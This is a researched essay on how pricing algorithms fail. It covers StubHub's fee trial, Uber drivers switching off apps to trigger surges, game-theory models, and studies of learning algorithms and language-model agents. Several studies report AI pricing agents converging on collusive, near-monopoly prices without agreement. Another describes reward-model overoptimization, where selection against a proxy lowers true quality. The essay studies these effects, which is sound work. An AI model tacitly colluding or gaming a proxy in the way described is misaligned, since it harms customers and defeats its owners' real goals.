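The total cost is the same in every row because the daily cost grows with the square of the price change, while the number of days falls by the same factor. The shop pays about four days' revenue for the information, however quickly it chooses to get it. If the shop would otherwise have charged 75, as in the last row of the earlier table, it would have lost 625 a day, so the experiment would recover its cost in 16 days. A shop whose estimate was already nearly right would need years to recover the cost.

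A program can try many prices and still get a biased estimate if its experiments coincide with a competitor's. This could happen in Hansen and colleagues' main simulations because the programs chose prices by a fixed formula. When both sellers instead used a program that picked a price at random 1 per cent of the time and otherwise charged the one with the best record, long-run prices stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 however steady demand was. This remedy for the biased estimate helped customers, but both sellers earned about a quarter less than they would have at 0.75.

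Randomisation would also stop the spiral in the airline example. The airline could protect 50 seats on some randomly chosen flights and 60 on the others, then compare total revenue, without needing a correct theory of who buys which ticket. It would find that it earned $15,000 with 60 protected seats and $14,000 with 50, so it would protect more seats instead of fewer.

### When a wrong demand model is good enough

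A program can find the right price even with a poor model of demand. Besbes and Zeevi argued for simple models in a 2015 paper about straight-line demand. Their argument is easiest to follow when the true demand curve is clearly not straight.

Suppose sales fall by about 2 per cent for every unit added to the price, following the curve 100 × e^(−price/50). Revenue is highest at a price of 50. The program, however, models sales as a straight line. It begins at a price of 20, makes small price changes in both directions to measure the slope there, and extends a line with that slope. The line predicts no sales at a price of 70, where the shop would sell about 25 units.

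The program still sets a better price. On this curve, the line always puts the best price halfway between the current price and 50, so the price moves from 20 to 35, then to 42.5, 46.3 and 48.1. The line is badly wrong far from the current price, but it has the right height and slope at that price, which is all the program needs to determine whether a small price change would raise or lower revenue. The price stops moving only where neither raising nor lowering it would increase revenue.

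This argument requires the program to measure the slope again near each new price, using price changes that weren't responses to demand, while demand stays much the same. The curve also can't bend so sharply that each step overshoots the target by more than the last. If q is sales, q′ is the slope and q″ is the rate at which the slope changes, the size of q × q″ ÷ (2 × q′²) has to stay below 1 near the best price. It equals one half in the example, so each step halves the remaining distance. Revenue should also have only one peak, because the program will settle on whichever peak it reaches first.

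Competition can break the first two conditions. Hansen and colleagues' appendix describes a 2015 study by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, the spiral-down researchers, in which two sellers each fit a straight line to their own past sales and ignore the other's price. If each seller knows how its own price affects its sales and has to learn only the general level of demand, prices settle at the competitive level. If they know the level but not the effect, prices settle where a single monopolist would set them. If they know neither, prices can end up almost anywhere, depending on where they started. A straight line was therefore adequate when the sellers knew their own price effect, but not when they had to infer it from prices that moved together.

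### Customers who see a lower price after buying

A pricing program can estimate elasticity correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Price cuts often look good in an item's own sales record because they bring in new buyers, but people who have just paid more may feel cheated.

*Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (Anderson and Simester, 2010) reports a randomised experiment with more than 50,000 customers of a retailer. Customers who bought a product and later saw the retailer selling it for less made fewer purchases afterwards. The effect was strongest among the retailer's most valuable customers, who had bought most recently and at the highest prices.

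The experiment measured the loss of later demand over 28 months. Average revenue from the affected customers fell by more than $90. Anderson and Simester report that many of these customers stopped buying from the firm. This apparent boycott lasted all 28 months and lowered the firm's profits by about $155,000. The researchers also found the same pattern at a second firm that sold a different type of product.

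A pricing program could easily miss this $155,000 loss, which is only about $3 for each of the 50,000 customers. The boycott also affected products whose prices hadn't changed, so a program that evaluates each price by that item's own revenue would attribute the extra sales to the price cut and the later decline to something else. This is the second form of the causal variant. Higher revenue from an item may have accompanied customer satisfaction in the past, but a discount can raise that revenue while driving away some of the firm's best customers.

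A firm that knows about the effect could refund the price difference to recent buyers. A $20 refund that prevents a $90 loss of revenue pays for itself if the firm makes more than 22 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. A program that maximises revenue from the discounted item would count the refund but not the $90 of revenue it preserves.

Customers also compare their prices with other people's. *Does Demand Fall When Customers Perceive That Prices Are Unfair* (Anderson and Simester, 2008) reports an earlier field test in which a mail-order catalogue firm charged more for larger sizes of women's clothing. Customers who needed those sizes appeared to think the difference unfair, and the policy reduced gross profit by 6 to 8 per cent. A program that tracked gross profit could have detected the loss during the trial. But a demand model based only on each item's own price could hardly have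 predicted it, because customers were reacting to the gap between two prices.

*Price Variation Antagonism and Firm Pricing Policies* uses data from a firm that tried several pricing schemes, which differed in how strongly prices responded to demand. Customers took advantage of the price changes, and the evidence didn't fit the idea that changes caused by demand antagonised them. This finding is compatible with *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, which doesn't imply that every price change makes customers angry. Customers who see that a quiet Tuesday is cheaper than a busy Saturday can choose Tuesday, but once they have paid the higher price, they no longer have that choice and may regret the purchase.

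The difference also matters for randomised pricing. If a shop charges 57 one morning and 53 the next for no visible reason, some customers will find that they paid more than they had to. Small changes are probably safe, but a large experiment could provoke the reaction that Anderson and Simester measured, and it would then cost more than the revenue lost on the test days.

Spann and colleagues argue that fear of a backlash discourages firms from adopting algorithmic pricing that customers would consider unfair. A manager who fears a backlash can avoid such pricing before any sales are lost, but a program that maximises short-term revenue won't account for later losses unless someone includes them in its objective.

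### Ticket fees shown at the checkout

The ticket marketplace StubHub ran a much larger and much shorter experiment, covering several million users. From January 2014, it had included all its fees in the first price a buyer saw. For about ten days in August 2015, it randomly assigned half of its American users to a version that showed the fees, roughly 15 per cent of the ticket price, only at the checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results in *Price Salience and Product Choice*.

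Users who saw the fees late spent almost 21 per cent more over the ten days. They were about 14 per cent more likely to buy at least one ticket, and those who bought spent 5.4 per cent more because they chose better seats. The effect was only a little smaller among users with at least ten recorded visits to the site, for whom showing the fees late still raised revenue by 15 per cent.

The click records suggest how this happened. Users in the late-fee group were 19 per cent more likely to select a ticket, since every ticket looked cheaper. When the fee appeared at the checkout, they were 45 per cent less likely to complete the purchase than users who had seen the full price from the start. Total sales still rose because so many more of them had reached the checkout.

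Some of the extra revenue came from people who hadn't known the price when they chose, so it is weaker evidence than usual that more people thought the tickets were worth their price. Even so, the available measurements don't show that demand fell later. Over the next 12 months, buyers from the late-fee group were 3.3 per cent less likely than the others to stop using StubHub. As a rough comparison, if late fees raised spending by 21 per cent for as long as a customer stayed, the rate at which customers leave would have to rise by 21 per cent to cancel the gain.

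Blake and colleagues advise caution about this figure. People who bought a ticket learned about the fees, but also whether StubHub was fast and reliable, and that may have brought them back. The comparison also omits the users most likely to feel misled, those who saw the fee at the checkout and left. StubHub couldn't track later purchases by people who hadn't logged in, so any loss of later demand among them is an inference, whereas Anderson and Simester measured such a loss directly.

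The clearest risk to StubHub was legal. *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021) reports that in June 2019 Canada's Competition Bureau fined StubHub's competitor Ticketmaster $4 million, plus $500,000 in costs, for misleading customers with fees shown late in the purchase. According to Deceptive Design, a website about such practices, the attorney general of Washington, DC, sued StubHub itself in August 2024, alleging that it used hidden fees and manipulative design to mislead consumers. StubHub's trial measured only ten days of revenue, so it could not capture the effect of a lawsuit filed nine years later. If StubHub loses, the fees will count as a failure under the definition used here, even if no customer left because of them.

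### What ten days can settle

If users are assigned at random, the 21 per cent gain is very unlikely to have come from a popular concert or a difference between the two groups. StubHub's assignment was slightly faulty. Everyone who logged in during the first half hour saw the fees late, and so did too many users of one combination of browser and operating system. Blake and colleagues excluded both sets, which left about two thirds of the site's users. They report that including everyone doesn't change the main results.

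People could also move between the groups. StubHub assigned browsers rather than people, so someone put off by the full price on a laptop might have bought on a phone that showed the fees late. The two groups also competed for the same tickets. An earlier StubHub trial, in 2012, avoided both problems by assigning whole events instead of users. It showed fees upfront for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches, and users were about 12 per cent less likely to buy tickets for those matches. With so few matches, the result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but the effect is in the same direction as in the later experiment.

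Later demand is harder to measure because the losses can be small and take time to appear. Suppose 40 per cent of a shop's buyers normally return within a year, and a new pricing policy would reduce that to 39 per cent. The shop would need to follow about 37,500 buyers in each group for the full year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It could adopt the new policy for most customers after ten days and keep a random group on the old one until the year is over. The shop would then detect the loss, but only after most customers had faced the new policy for a year.

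Even a year-long trial of this design would miss changes that occur only when everyone faces the new policy. After the 2015 trial, StubHub switched its whole site to late fees. Blake and colleagues found that sellers then listed better seats, which buyers had become more willing to choose, and were more likely to ask for round-number prices. During the trial, sellers had faced a mix of buyers from both groups and couldn't set different prices for each, so the 21 per cent gain doesn't include the effect of these changes.

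## Price data and game theory on drivers and rivals who exploit the algorithm

People who know which data a pricing program uses can alter that data to change prices, whereas StubHub's buyers only reacted to the prices they saw. The best-documented cases involve Uber and Lyft drivers, who earn more when the companies' software registers a shortage of cars. Calling these cases adversarial is again an interpretation, because the journalists and researchers who studied them didn't use that label.

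### Switch-offs at Reagan National Airport

A parking lot outside Reagan National Airport, near Washington, fills with 120 to 150 ride-hailing drivers waiting for the evening rush. In May 2019, WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* described how drivers there turned off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night. The software registered a shortage, although the cars hadn't moved, and raised the fare. The drivers then turned their apps back on and took riders at the higher price. (The figure of 120 to 150 is for the whole lot, not for those who took part.)

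In *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019), one driver said they knew when planes landed and went offline about five minutes before. This added $10 or $12 to the fare, and sometimes $19. Gizmodo's *Are Uber and Lyft Drivers Gaming Surge Pricing* adds that one driver watched the fare on a different app and told the others when to come back online.

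The drivers blamed low pay and said that Uber kept 35 to 40 per cent of the fare. Uber replied that the behaviour was "neither widespread or permissible" and that it had technical safeguards against it. Lyft said it could remove drivers who did this, and that most of its drivers earned about $20 an hour. In June, Salon (2019) reported that drivers across the country had since told similar stories. Their accounts cast some doubt on Uber's claim that the behaviour was not widespread, but Uber is probably the only party with the data to determine how common it was.

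The practice was at least two years old by then. Lior Zalmanson of New York University and two researchers at Warwick Business School, Mareike Möhlmann and Ola Henfridsson, had interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts on the forum Uberpeople. In one exchange, a driver told the others to stay logged off until prices surged. When someone warned that Uber would find out, the first driver replied that it already knew, because this happened every week. The interviews and posts show that drivers tried to cause surges, but not how often they succeeded.

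In Goodhart terms, the number of drivers online is a proxy for the number available. The two normally match, but they diverged at the airport because the higher fare rewarded drivers for going offline. This is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call a normal cobra effect. The problem may not show up in short-term revenue. If Uber keeps a quarter of each fare, a false surge that raises the fare from $16 to $26 increases its share from $4 to $6.50. Uber loses revenue later if riders who paid $10 extra for a car that was available all along take a taxi next time.

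### A game with two drivers

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, reduce the drivers' incentives to a game between two drivers who compete for an average of one to two riders. Each driver either stays online or briefly switches off. The fare depends on how many are still online:

fare = base fare + maximum surge × (riders − drivers online) ÷ riders

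There is no surge if at least as many drivers as riders are online. The game also assumes that a driver who has gone offline can return and accept a ride before the software lowers the fare again.

Suppose there are 1.8 riders on average, the base fare is $10 and the maximum surge is $20. If both drivers stay on, the fare is $10 and each has a 90 per cent chance of a rider, so each expects to earn $9. If one switches off, the fare rises to $18.89. The driver who stayed on is certain to get a rider at that fare. The other comes back online with an 80 per cent chance of a rider, and so expects $15.11. If both switch off, the fare reaches $30 and each expects $27.

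Switching off is therefore better whatever the other driver does. Lowering the maximum surge to $5 doesn't change that, but lowering it to $2 does.

| Maximum surge | Earnings if the other driver stays on | Earnings if the other driver switches off | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | on $9.00, off $15.11 | on $18.89, off $27.00 | Off |
| $5 | on $9.00, off $9.78 | on $12.22, off $13.50 | Off |
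| $2 | on $9.00, off $8.71 | on $10.89, off $10.80 | On |

Staying on is always the better choice only if the maximum surge is below about $2.20. But a surge capped at 22 per cent of the fare would do little to attract drivers in a real shortage. Even at $2, drivers are still tempted to cooperate, since two who both switch off earn $10.80 each instead of $9. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each driver gains by breaking an agreement that would benefit both.

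### Fewer riders, or riders who mind the price

Low demand makes switching off riskier, because a driver who returns may find no riders left. Price-sensitive demand has a similar effect, since some riders give up when the fare rises. The next table keeps the $10 base fare and varies the level of demand and its price sensitivity.

| Average riders | Riders lost per $1 of surge | Maximum surge | Earnings if the other driver stays on | Earnings if the other driver switches off | Better choice |
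|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | none | $20 | on $6.00, off $2.67 | on $13.33, off $18.00 | Same as the other driver |
| 1.2 | none | $5 | on $6.00, off $2.17 | on $10.83, off $9.00 | On |
| 1.8 | 3% | $20 | on $9.00, off $6.04 | on $18.89, off $10.80 | On |
| 2.0 | 3% | $20 | on $10.00, off $8.00 | on $20.00, off $12.00 | On |
| 2.0 | 3% | $5 | on $10.00, off $10.63 | on $12.50, off $12.75 | Off |

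In the first row, two drivers will both switch off if each trusts the other to do it, and both will stay on if neither trusts the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

The last two rows show how a cap on the surge can backfire. A high surge deters drivers from switching off because it makes riders leave, and the cap removes that deterrent. With a maximum of $20, one driver who switches off raises the fare by $10, and 30 per cent of the riders leave. That leaves 1.4 riders, so the returning driver has a 40 per cent chance of a ride. With a maximum of $5, the fare rises by $2.50 and fewer than 8 per cent of riders leave, so the returning driver has an 85 per cent chance.

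Schröder and colleagues conclude that limiting the surge doesn't effectively prevent switch-offs and may encourage them when demand is highly elastic. Their own game has exceptions. For example, a $5 cap ends the switch-offs when there are 1.2 riders who don't mind the price. But a company would have to know local demand fairly well to predict whether a particular cap would help, whereas New York's emergency cap could at least be relied on to keep fares below a known level.

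### A lot full of drivers

Two drivers can agree to switch off together more easily than 150 can. In the supplement to their preprint, Schröder and colleagues analyse a market with many drivers and an equal number of potential riders. The drivers as a group still gain from switching off, but any one driver earns more by staying online while others switch off, so the practice depends on cooperation.

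A cap can also fail here because the surge equals the maximum multiplied by the share of drivers who are offline, so drivers can offset a lower maximum by switching off in greater numbers. With a base fare of $10 and a loss of 3 per cent of riders for each dollar of surge, drivers as a group earn most when the surge is about $11.67. To reach that surge, 58 per cent of drivers must be offline if the maximum is $20, and 78 per cent if it is $15. Riders pay $21.67 in both cases, and only a maximum below $11.67 would lower the fare.

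A third version, loosely based on Reagan National, has 160 drivers and a base fare of $16. If all the drivers stay online, they earn an average of $12 an hour. They could raise this to $14.39 by taking turns offline, with about 57 per cent of them offline at any time. The fare would be $27.14, and 29 per cent of riders would not travel, under the model's assumptions about what riders will pay. In this version the fare adjusts instantly, so drivers can't personally profit from a surge by coming back online. The group still gains, which suggests that faster software alone would not remove the incentive.

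When Schröder and colleagues assumed that drivers would stay offline for at most 20 minutes, and only once per ride, the simulated fare rose in short, repeated spikes of nearly equal height. They could then look for this pattern in real prices.

### Looking for false surges in 28 million price estimates

Outsiders can see fares but not how many drivers are online. Schröder and colleagues recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates between 31 May and 25 June 2019. The estimates covered 137 routes, 63 of them from airports, in 59 urban areas on six continents. The researchers requested an estimate for each route every 2 to 30 seconds.

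They started with Reagan National, where drivers had admitted to the practice. From each estimate they subtracted the ordinary cost of the trip, which depends on distance and traffic, and treated the remainder as the surge. During the morning and evening commute, the surge lasted for hours, plausibly because cars were stuck in traffic. Later in the evening, when traffic was light, it repeatedly rose by about $10 for some 20 minutes and then fell.

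To check whether passengers had caused these spikes, the researchers counted the seats on arriving planes. On the evening they examined most closely, the correlation between seats and surge was at most 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match, so arrivals explain little of the pattern. The comparison assumes that planes were equally full and that the same share of passengers on each wanted an Uber. The weak correlation also conflicts slightly with the drivers' account, since switch-offs timed to landings should produce surges that follow landings. But a plane landed about every two minutes, so drivers who spoke of switching off "before the planes land" may have meant little more than that they did it at busy times.

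For the other routes, the researchers measured how much the surge changed from minute to minute. They separated the slow changes caused by traffic from the fast ones caused by surge pricing, and recorded the size and frequency of the fast changes. Routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai resembled Reagan National on both measures. Brussels and Johannesburg had almost no fast changes, while San Francisco's airport had large but infrequent ones.

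This method can identify suspicious routes, but Schröder and colleagues caution that the similarity doesn't imply that drivers caused all the surges there, and that confirming it may require observing the drivers directly. All 12 railway-station routes had large surges, for example, but hundreds of passengers can get off a train at once, which would cause a real shortage of drivers. The routes also don't fall into clear groups, so any line between normal and suspicious prices is partly a matter of choice.

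Uber capped the surge at Reagan National after the news reports, but the price spikes continued. The cap is why the spikes that Schröder and colleagues recorded there all stop at the same height. Finding out whether the spikes became rarer would require a comparison with fares from before the cap.

### Adding a sum instead of multiplying the fare

Drivers can also exploit surge pricing individually, by refusing less profitable trips. Uber used to multiply the fare during a surge, so a factor of 2 doubled a driver's pay for any trip. In *Driver Surge Pricing*, Garg and Nazerzadeh (2021) examine why this rewards drivers for being selective, and what happens when Uber adds a fixed sum instead. Nazerzadeh worked at Uber as well as the University of Southern California, and they present the paper as the theoretical foundation for the additive surge that Uber had begun to introduce.

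Multiplying fares during a surge can lead drivers to refuse short trips, because the factor at the start of a trip applies until the end, even if the surge is over by then. Suppose a driver normally earns $30 an hour while carrying passengers, fares have doubled, and the surge will end in 15 minutes. The driver can accept a ten-minute trip now or wait five minutes for a 40-minute one. The short trip pays $10. After another five-minute wait, the surge is over, and half an hour at the normal rate brings in $15, for a total of $25 in 45 minutes. Waiting for the long trip brings in $40 in the same time, so the driver refuses the short one and its passenger has to wait.

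The company could instead add $12.50 to every surge trip, which would cost it the same as doubling the fare if short and long trips are equally common. A short surge trip would then pay $17.50 and the normal trip after it $15. Together they would pay $32.50, the same as one long surge trip, so the driver would no longer gain by refusing either.

Garg and Nazerzadeh call a payment rule incentive-compatible if drivers maximise their long-run earnings by accepting every trip. Paying in proportion to time has this property when demand never changes, but not when surges come and go. Drivers then do better to refuse short trips during a surge and long trips outside one, because a long trip at the normal rate could make them miss the next surge. The rule they derive for surge trips is:

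pay = rate × trip length + premium × chance that the surge is off when the trip ends

If surges average 15 minutes and the gaps between them average an hour, that chance is about 45 per cent for a ten-minute trip, 65 per cent for a 20-minute trip and 80 per cent for an hour-long trip. The chance levels off as trips get longer, so a fixed sum is a good approximation for most trips and is much easier to display on a driver's map.

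A fixed sum isn't always better than multiplying the fare. Multiplication works well when a surge lasts most of the day, because drivers can expect their next trip to be a surge trip too. If surges are extremely profitable, drivers paid a fixed sum may refuse long trips so they can collect it more often. And if ordinary periods pay too little compared with surges, no payment rule can get drivers to accept every trip during those periods.

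Garg and Nazerzadeh used 503,383 trips from RideAustin, a non-profit ride-hailing company in Texas that multiplied its fares by a surge factor. For each trip, they compared the driver's earnings over the next 90 minutes with those of another driver who was free nearby. At high surge factors, drivers would often have earned more by refusing a short trip. Garg and Nazerzadeh then recalculated drivers' pay, replacing the surge factor with fixed sums that cost the same in total, and short trips during high surges became worth about $15 an hour more. The data and code are public, which eases the concern about Uber's involvement. But the recalculation is a simulation, and it assumes drivers would have made the same trips under either rule.

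The redesign addresses which trips a driver accepts but not mass switch-offs, because Garg and Nazerzadeh model a single driver who is already online and can't influence when a surge begins. The fare formula in the two-driver game adds a sum to the base fare, and switching off is still profitable. The airport drivers also described their surges in dollars, which suggests they were already receiving a fixed sum. A fixed sum might even help them cooperate, since everyone in the lot gets the same bonus however long the next trip is.

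A rule aimed at drivers who return to the app would work better, at least in the game. Suppose any driver who has just switched off gets only the base fare on the next ride. With 1.8 riders and a maximum surge of $20, staying on would then earn more than switching off whatever the other driver did. If the other driver stayed on, staying on would earn $9 and switching off $8. If the other driver switched off, staying on would earn $18.89 and switching off $9. At a real airport, the rule would also penalise drivers who had logged off to eat, and others might respond by staying online and declining trips.

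### Rivals who steer a seller's program

A rival can exploit a pricing program alone, because the rival's price is often one of the program's inputs. Suppose two shops sell the same heater, which costs them $60. Each day 100 people buy from whichever shop is cheaper, at any price up to $150. One shop's program checks the other shop's price at midnight and charges $1 less all the next day.

The rival normally charges $100, so the program sets a price of $99 and its shop gets all the customers. Once the rival has worked out the rule, it can cut its price to $98 just after midnight and make $3,800 a day. It can make more by raising its price to $140 for the five minutes around midnight. The program then sets a price of $139, and the rival sells 100 heaters at $138 for a profit of $7,800, while the shop with the program sells none.

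Here, too, a cap helps only partly. If the program may not charge more than $110, the rival charges $109 and makes $4,900. Customers pay less than they would without the cap, but the shop still loses every sale. The rival can also push the program's price down. If the rival briefly shows a price of $61, the program drops to $60, and the rival can buy up the shop's stock at cost.

Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye studied this kind of manipulation in 2023. In their model, an attacker learns how its competitors' algorithms respond and uses this to raise its own profit at their expense. Competitors who lose a lot of money will eventually change their algorithms or turn them off. The attacker may therefore prefer to steer prices so that its competitors also earn more and have no reason to intervene.

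This can happen under the demand formula from Hansen and colleagues' simulations. Two sellers who each choose their best response to the other's price end up at the competitive price of 0.40. If one seller knows that the other's program will always respond this way, it can raise its price to 0.457, and the program will raise its own to 0.419. The first seller then earns about 1.6 per cent more than before. The seller whose program was manipulated earns almost 10 per cent more, because it now has the lower price.

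As in those simulations, both sellers gain at their customers' expense, so this isn't a pricing failure for the second seller unless the prices break a legal limit. That seller might never notice the manipulation, so a lack of complaints from sellers is poor evidence that it doesn't happen.

### Keeping the rule secret

In the 2017 blog post that introduced the four variants, Garrabrant suggested that a principal could sometimes protect itself by keeping its proxy secret, provided its adversaries weren't too capable. Uber's surge algorithm was secret, but this didn't help because drivers needed only the general principle. Schneier (2017), in *Uber Drivers Hacking the System to Cause Surge Pricing*, quotes a forum post that gives the principle as "Less supply high demand = surge."

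Surge pricing can't draw drivers to a shortage unless they know that shortages raise their pay, and Uber shows them a map of where that is happening. Homeowners didn't need to know how Zillow's program worked to accept only its generous offers.

Secrecy may also provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Zalmanson told Youn that when drivers feel an opaque system is working against their wages, some try to regain control by gaming it. This is an interpretation based on interviews, and the drivers at Reagan National mostly talked about money, but it means a company can't assume that secrecy is harmless.

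The heater shop would have the same difficulty, because its rival could find the midnight rule by changing its own price at different hours and watching the shop's price the next day. Checking the rival's price at a random minute each day would protect the shop better. Even if the rival knew this rule, a false price that lasted five minutes would have only a 1 in 288 chance of fooling the program. To be sure of fooling it, the rival would have to charge $140 all day and lose its customers.

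## Simulations and trials with learning algorithms and AI agents

The heater shop lost its sales because its program followed a fixed rule that a rival could work out. A more capable program might spot the false price at midnight, or start using the trick itself. Better estimates should reduce regressional failures, and better causal reasoning should reduce causal ones. But more intensive search could make extremal failures worse, and more skilful exploitation could do the same for adversarial ones. Experiments with learning algorithms and AI agents offer some evidence on each of these guesses.

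### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists published an experiment whose design most later studies have copied. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to supply. Each seller's program uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much each possible price is likely to earn in the long run, given both sellers' last prices. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 pairs of last prices, so the table has 3,375 entries. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, sometimes tries one at random, and updates one entry after each period.

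The programs couldn't communicate and began with no knowledge of the market, yet they learned to keep prices above the competitive level, at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price alone. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both later returned to the high price.

Researchers measure such results by the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

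The profit gain is 0 under competition and 1 if the sellers earn as much as a single owner of both products would. In the usual version of this market, each seller earns 22.29 per period at the competitive price of 1.47 and 33.75 at the monopoly price of 1.92. A profit of 25.73 is therefore a gain of 0.3, or 30 per cent of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit.

Q-learning needed about a million periods, which is more than a century if prices change every hour. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) reduced this to about 50,000 periods, or just under six years, with a newer method called soft actor-critic. This method replaces Q-learning's table of estimates with neural networks, so the result of charging one price also updates the estimates for nearby prices.

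Profit gains in Frick's 100 runs ranged from 10 to 60 per cent, with a mean of about 30 per cent. But sellers who picked prices at random from the permitted range would achieve about 40 per cent. A high profit gain therefore doesn't prove that the programs have learned to collude.

To check, Frick stopped the learning, forced one seller to undercut the other for one period, and let both programs carry on. In 36 per cent of these tests, the rival's response cost the seller at least as much as it had gained by undercutting. In the rest, the net gain was typically a few hundredths of a per cent. The test has limits, because 41 per cent of price cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive.

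Another algorithm reached gains above 80 per cent in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever its rival did. Its owner would do well only until a competitor noticed and undercut it.

As in Hansen and colleagues' simulations, high prices that benefit both sellers are a failure for the sellers only if they break the law. A violation of competition law generally requires an agreement, and these programs don't make one.

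### Language models as price-setters

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in the same market. Language models need no training on a particular market and can start from a written instruction. In each of 300 periods, each agent received its goal, its costs, prices and its own results from the last 100 periods, and the notes it had written the period before. It then wrote new notes and set a price. It wasn't given the demand formula or told that its competitor was also an AI agent.

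Fish and colleagues first tested whether each model could find the best price with no competitor. OpenAI's GPT-4 did so in all three runs, and four weaker models never did. This supports the guess that more capable models make better estimates. But demand in the test contained no noise, so no lucky week could mislead the agent, and the test provides almost no evidence about the regressional variant.

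The agents also could not make the hotel's mistake of thinking that high prices cause high demand, because the market had no busy and quiet days. When asked directly, GPT-4 agents agreed that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. This belief is correct, but a harder test would be to give an agent confounded sales records and see whether it raises the price on quiet nights.

The main experiment compared two instructions, both of which told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The first also warned against actions that undermine profitability. The second mentioned risky or aggressive options and noted that undercutting the competitor typically increases sales volume. Over 21 runs each, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to clearly higher prices and near-monopoly profits. When agents with different instructions faced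 each other, the one with the second instruction charged less and earned more.

The agents' notes help explain the difference. Agents given the first instruction wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small beside a monopoly margin of 0.92, but they show that the notes influenced prices.

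When Fish and colleagues added to the second instruction that early profit is better than late profit, the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, although economic theory suggests that sellers who care less about the future should find it harder to collude. An owner could choose any of these wordings in good faith without knowing what prices would result.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first instruction. Average profit was 27.19, a gain of about 43 per cent. GPT-4's gain had been close to 100 per cent with the same instruction, so the more capable model colluded less, but its prices were still well above the competitive level.

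*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a similar difference between the instructions, though at lower prices. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the first instruction and 29 per cent with the second. Adding a warning to the instructions only partly reduced prices, while subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level. This suggests that these agents responded more to a change in the proxy than to a request.

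### Prices too high for the sellers themselves

Some agents have set prices so high that their own firms lost money. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning off or at its minimum. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table covers markets in which all four sellers used the same model, with 20 runs each.

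| Model | Average price | Average profit gain | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 17 runs with near-monopoly profits |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 16 with near-monopoly profits, 4 priced far too high |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 10 with near-competitive profits |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 14 priced far too high, 2 below cost |

In the four failed Gemini runs, every seller opened at 3.00 and stayed there. Under the demand formula, about 93 per cent of customers buy nothing at those prices, and each seller earns 0.034 per period instead of the competitive profit of 0.082. A seller who cut its price to 2.00 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 14 times as much. The agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

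The GPT agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices. As with the two Amazon booksellers, the extremal label fits poorly, because no search for higher profit had pushed the prices up. These failures came from too little optimisation, so a more capable agent should avoid them.

### What happens when the search gets harder

The clearest measurements of the effects of harder optimisation come from outside pricing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) examined language models that were trained using a reward model, or whose answers were selected using one. A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer. A larger reward model stood in for people's real preferences, so the researchers could measure both the proxy and the goal.

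In the simplest method, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The true quality of that answer followed this formula:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how much the selected answers differ from the model's ordinary ones, and d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2.

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
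|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The true score rises, levels off and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. The paper attributes the steady part of the shortfall to the regressional variant. It attributes the eventual decline mostly to the extremal variant, because a harder search finds answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

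In pricing, the demand model corresponds to the reward model, and the combinations of price, discount and customer group correspond to the answers to choose from. Larger reward models and more data to train them gave better true scores, but increasing the size of the model that wrote the answers from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the gap between proxy and goal. The effect of capability on the extremal variant therefore depends on which part of the system improves, since a better demand model delays the decline and a wider search makes it come sooner.

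The experiments used models from the GPT-3 series and only two sizes of answering model, so this is early evidence. The paper did not measure the adversarial variant, on the grounds that its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. It warned that its formulas might no longer hold once models could do so.

### Agents that exploit other sellers

By 2026, language models could do well against other pricing programs, though not always by exploiting them. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. One type of agent saw only a summary of its own results and chose a range of prices for the next 25 periods. Against four standard learning algorithms, it earned 71 to 72 per cent of the total profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by charging less while the algorithms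 were still experimenting.

The owners of the slower programs lost money to ordinary competition, although the case looks adversarial. The agent needed no knowledge of its opponents' rules, and Bichler and colleagues reproduced much of its behaviour with a simple formula that favours recently profitable prices, is cautious about higher ones, and uses no information about the competitor.

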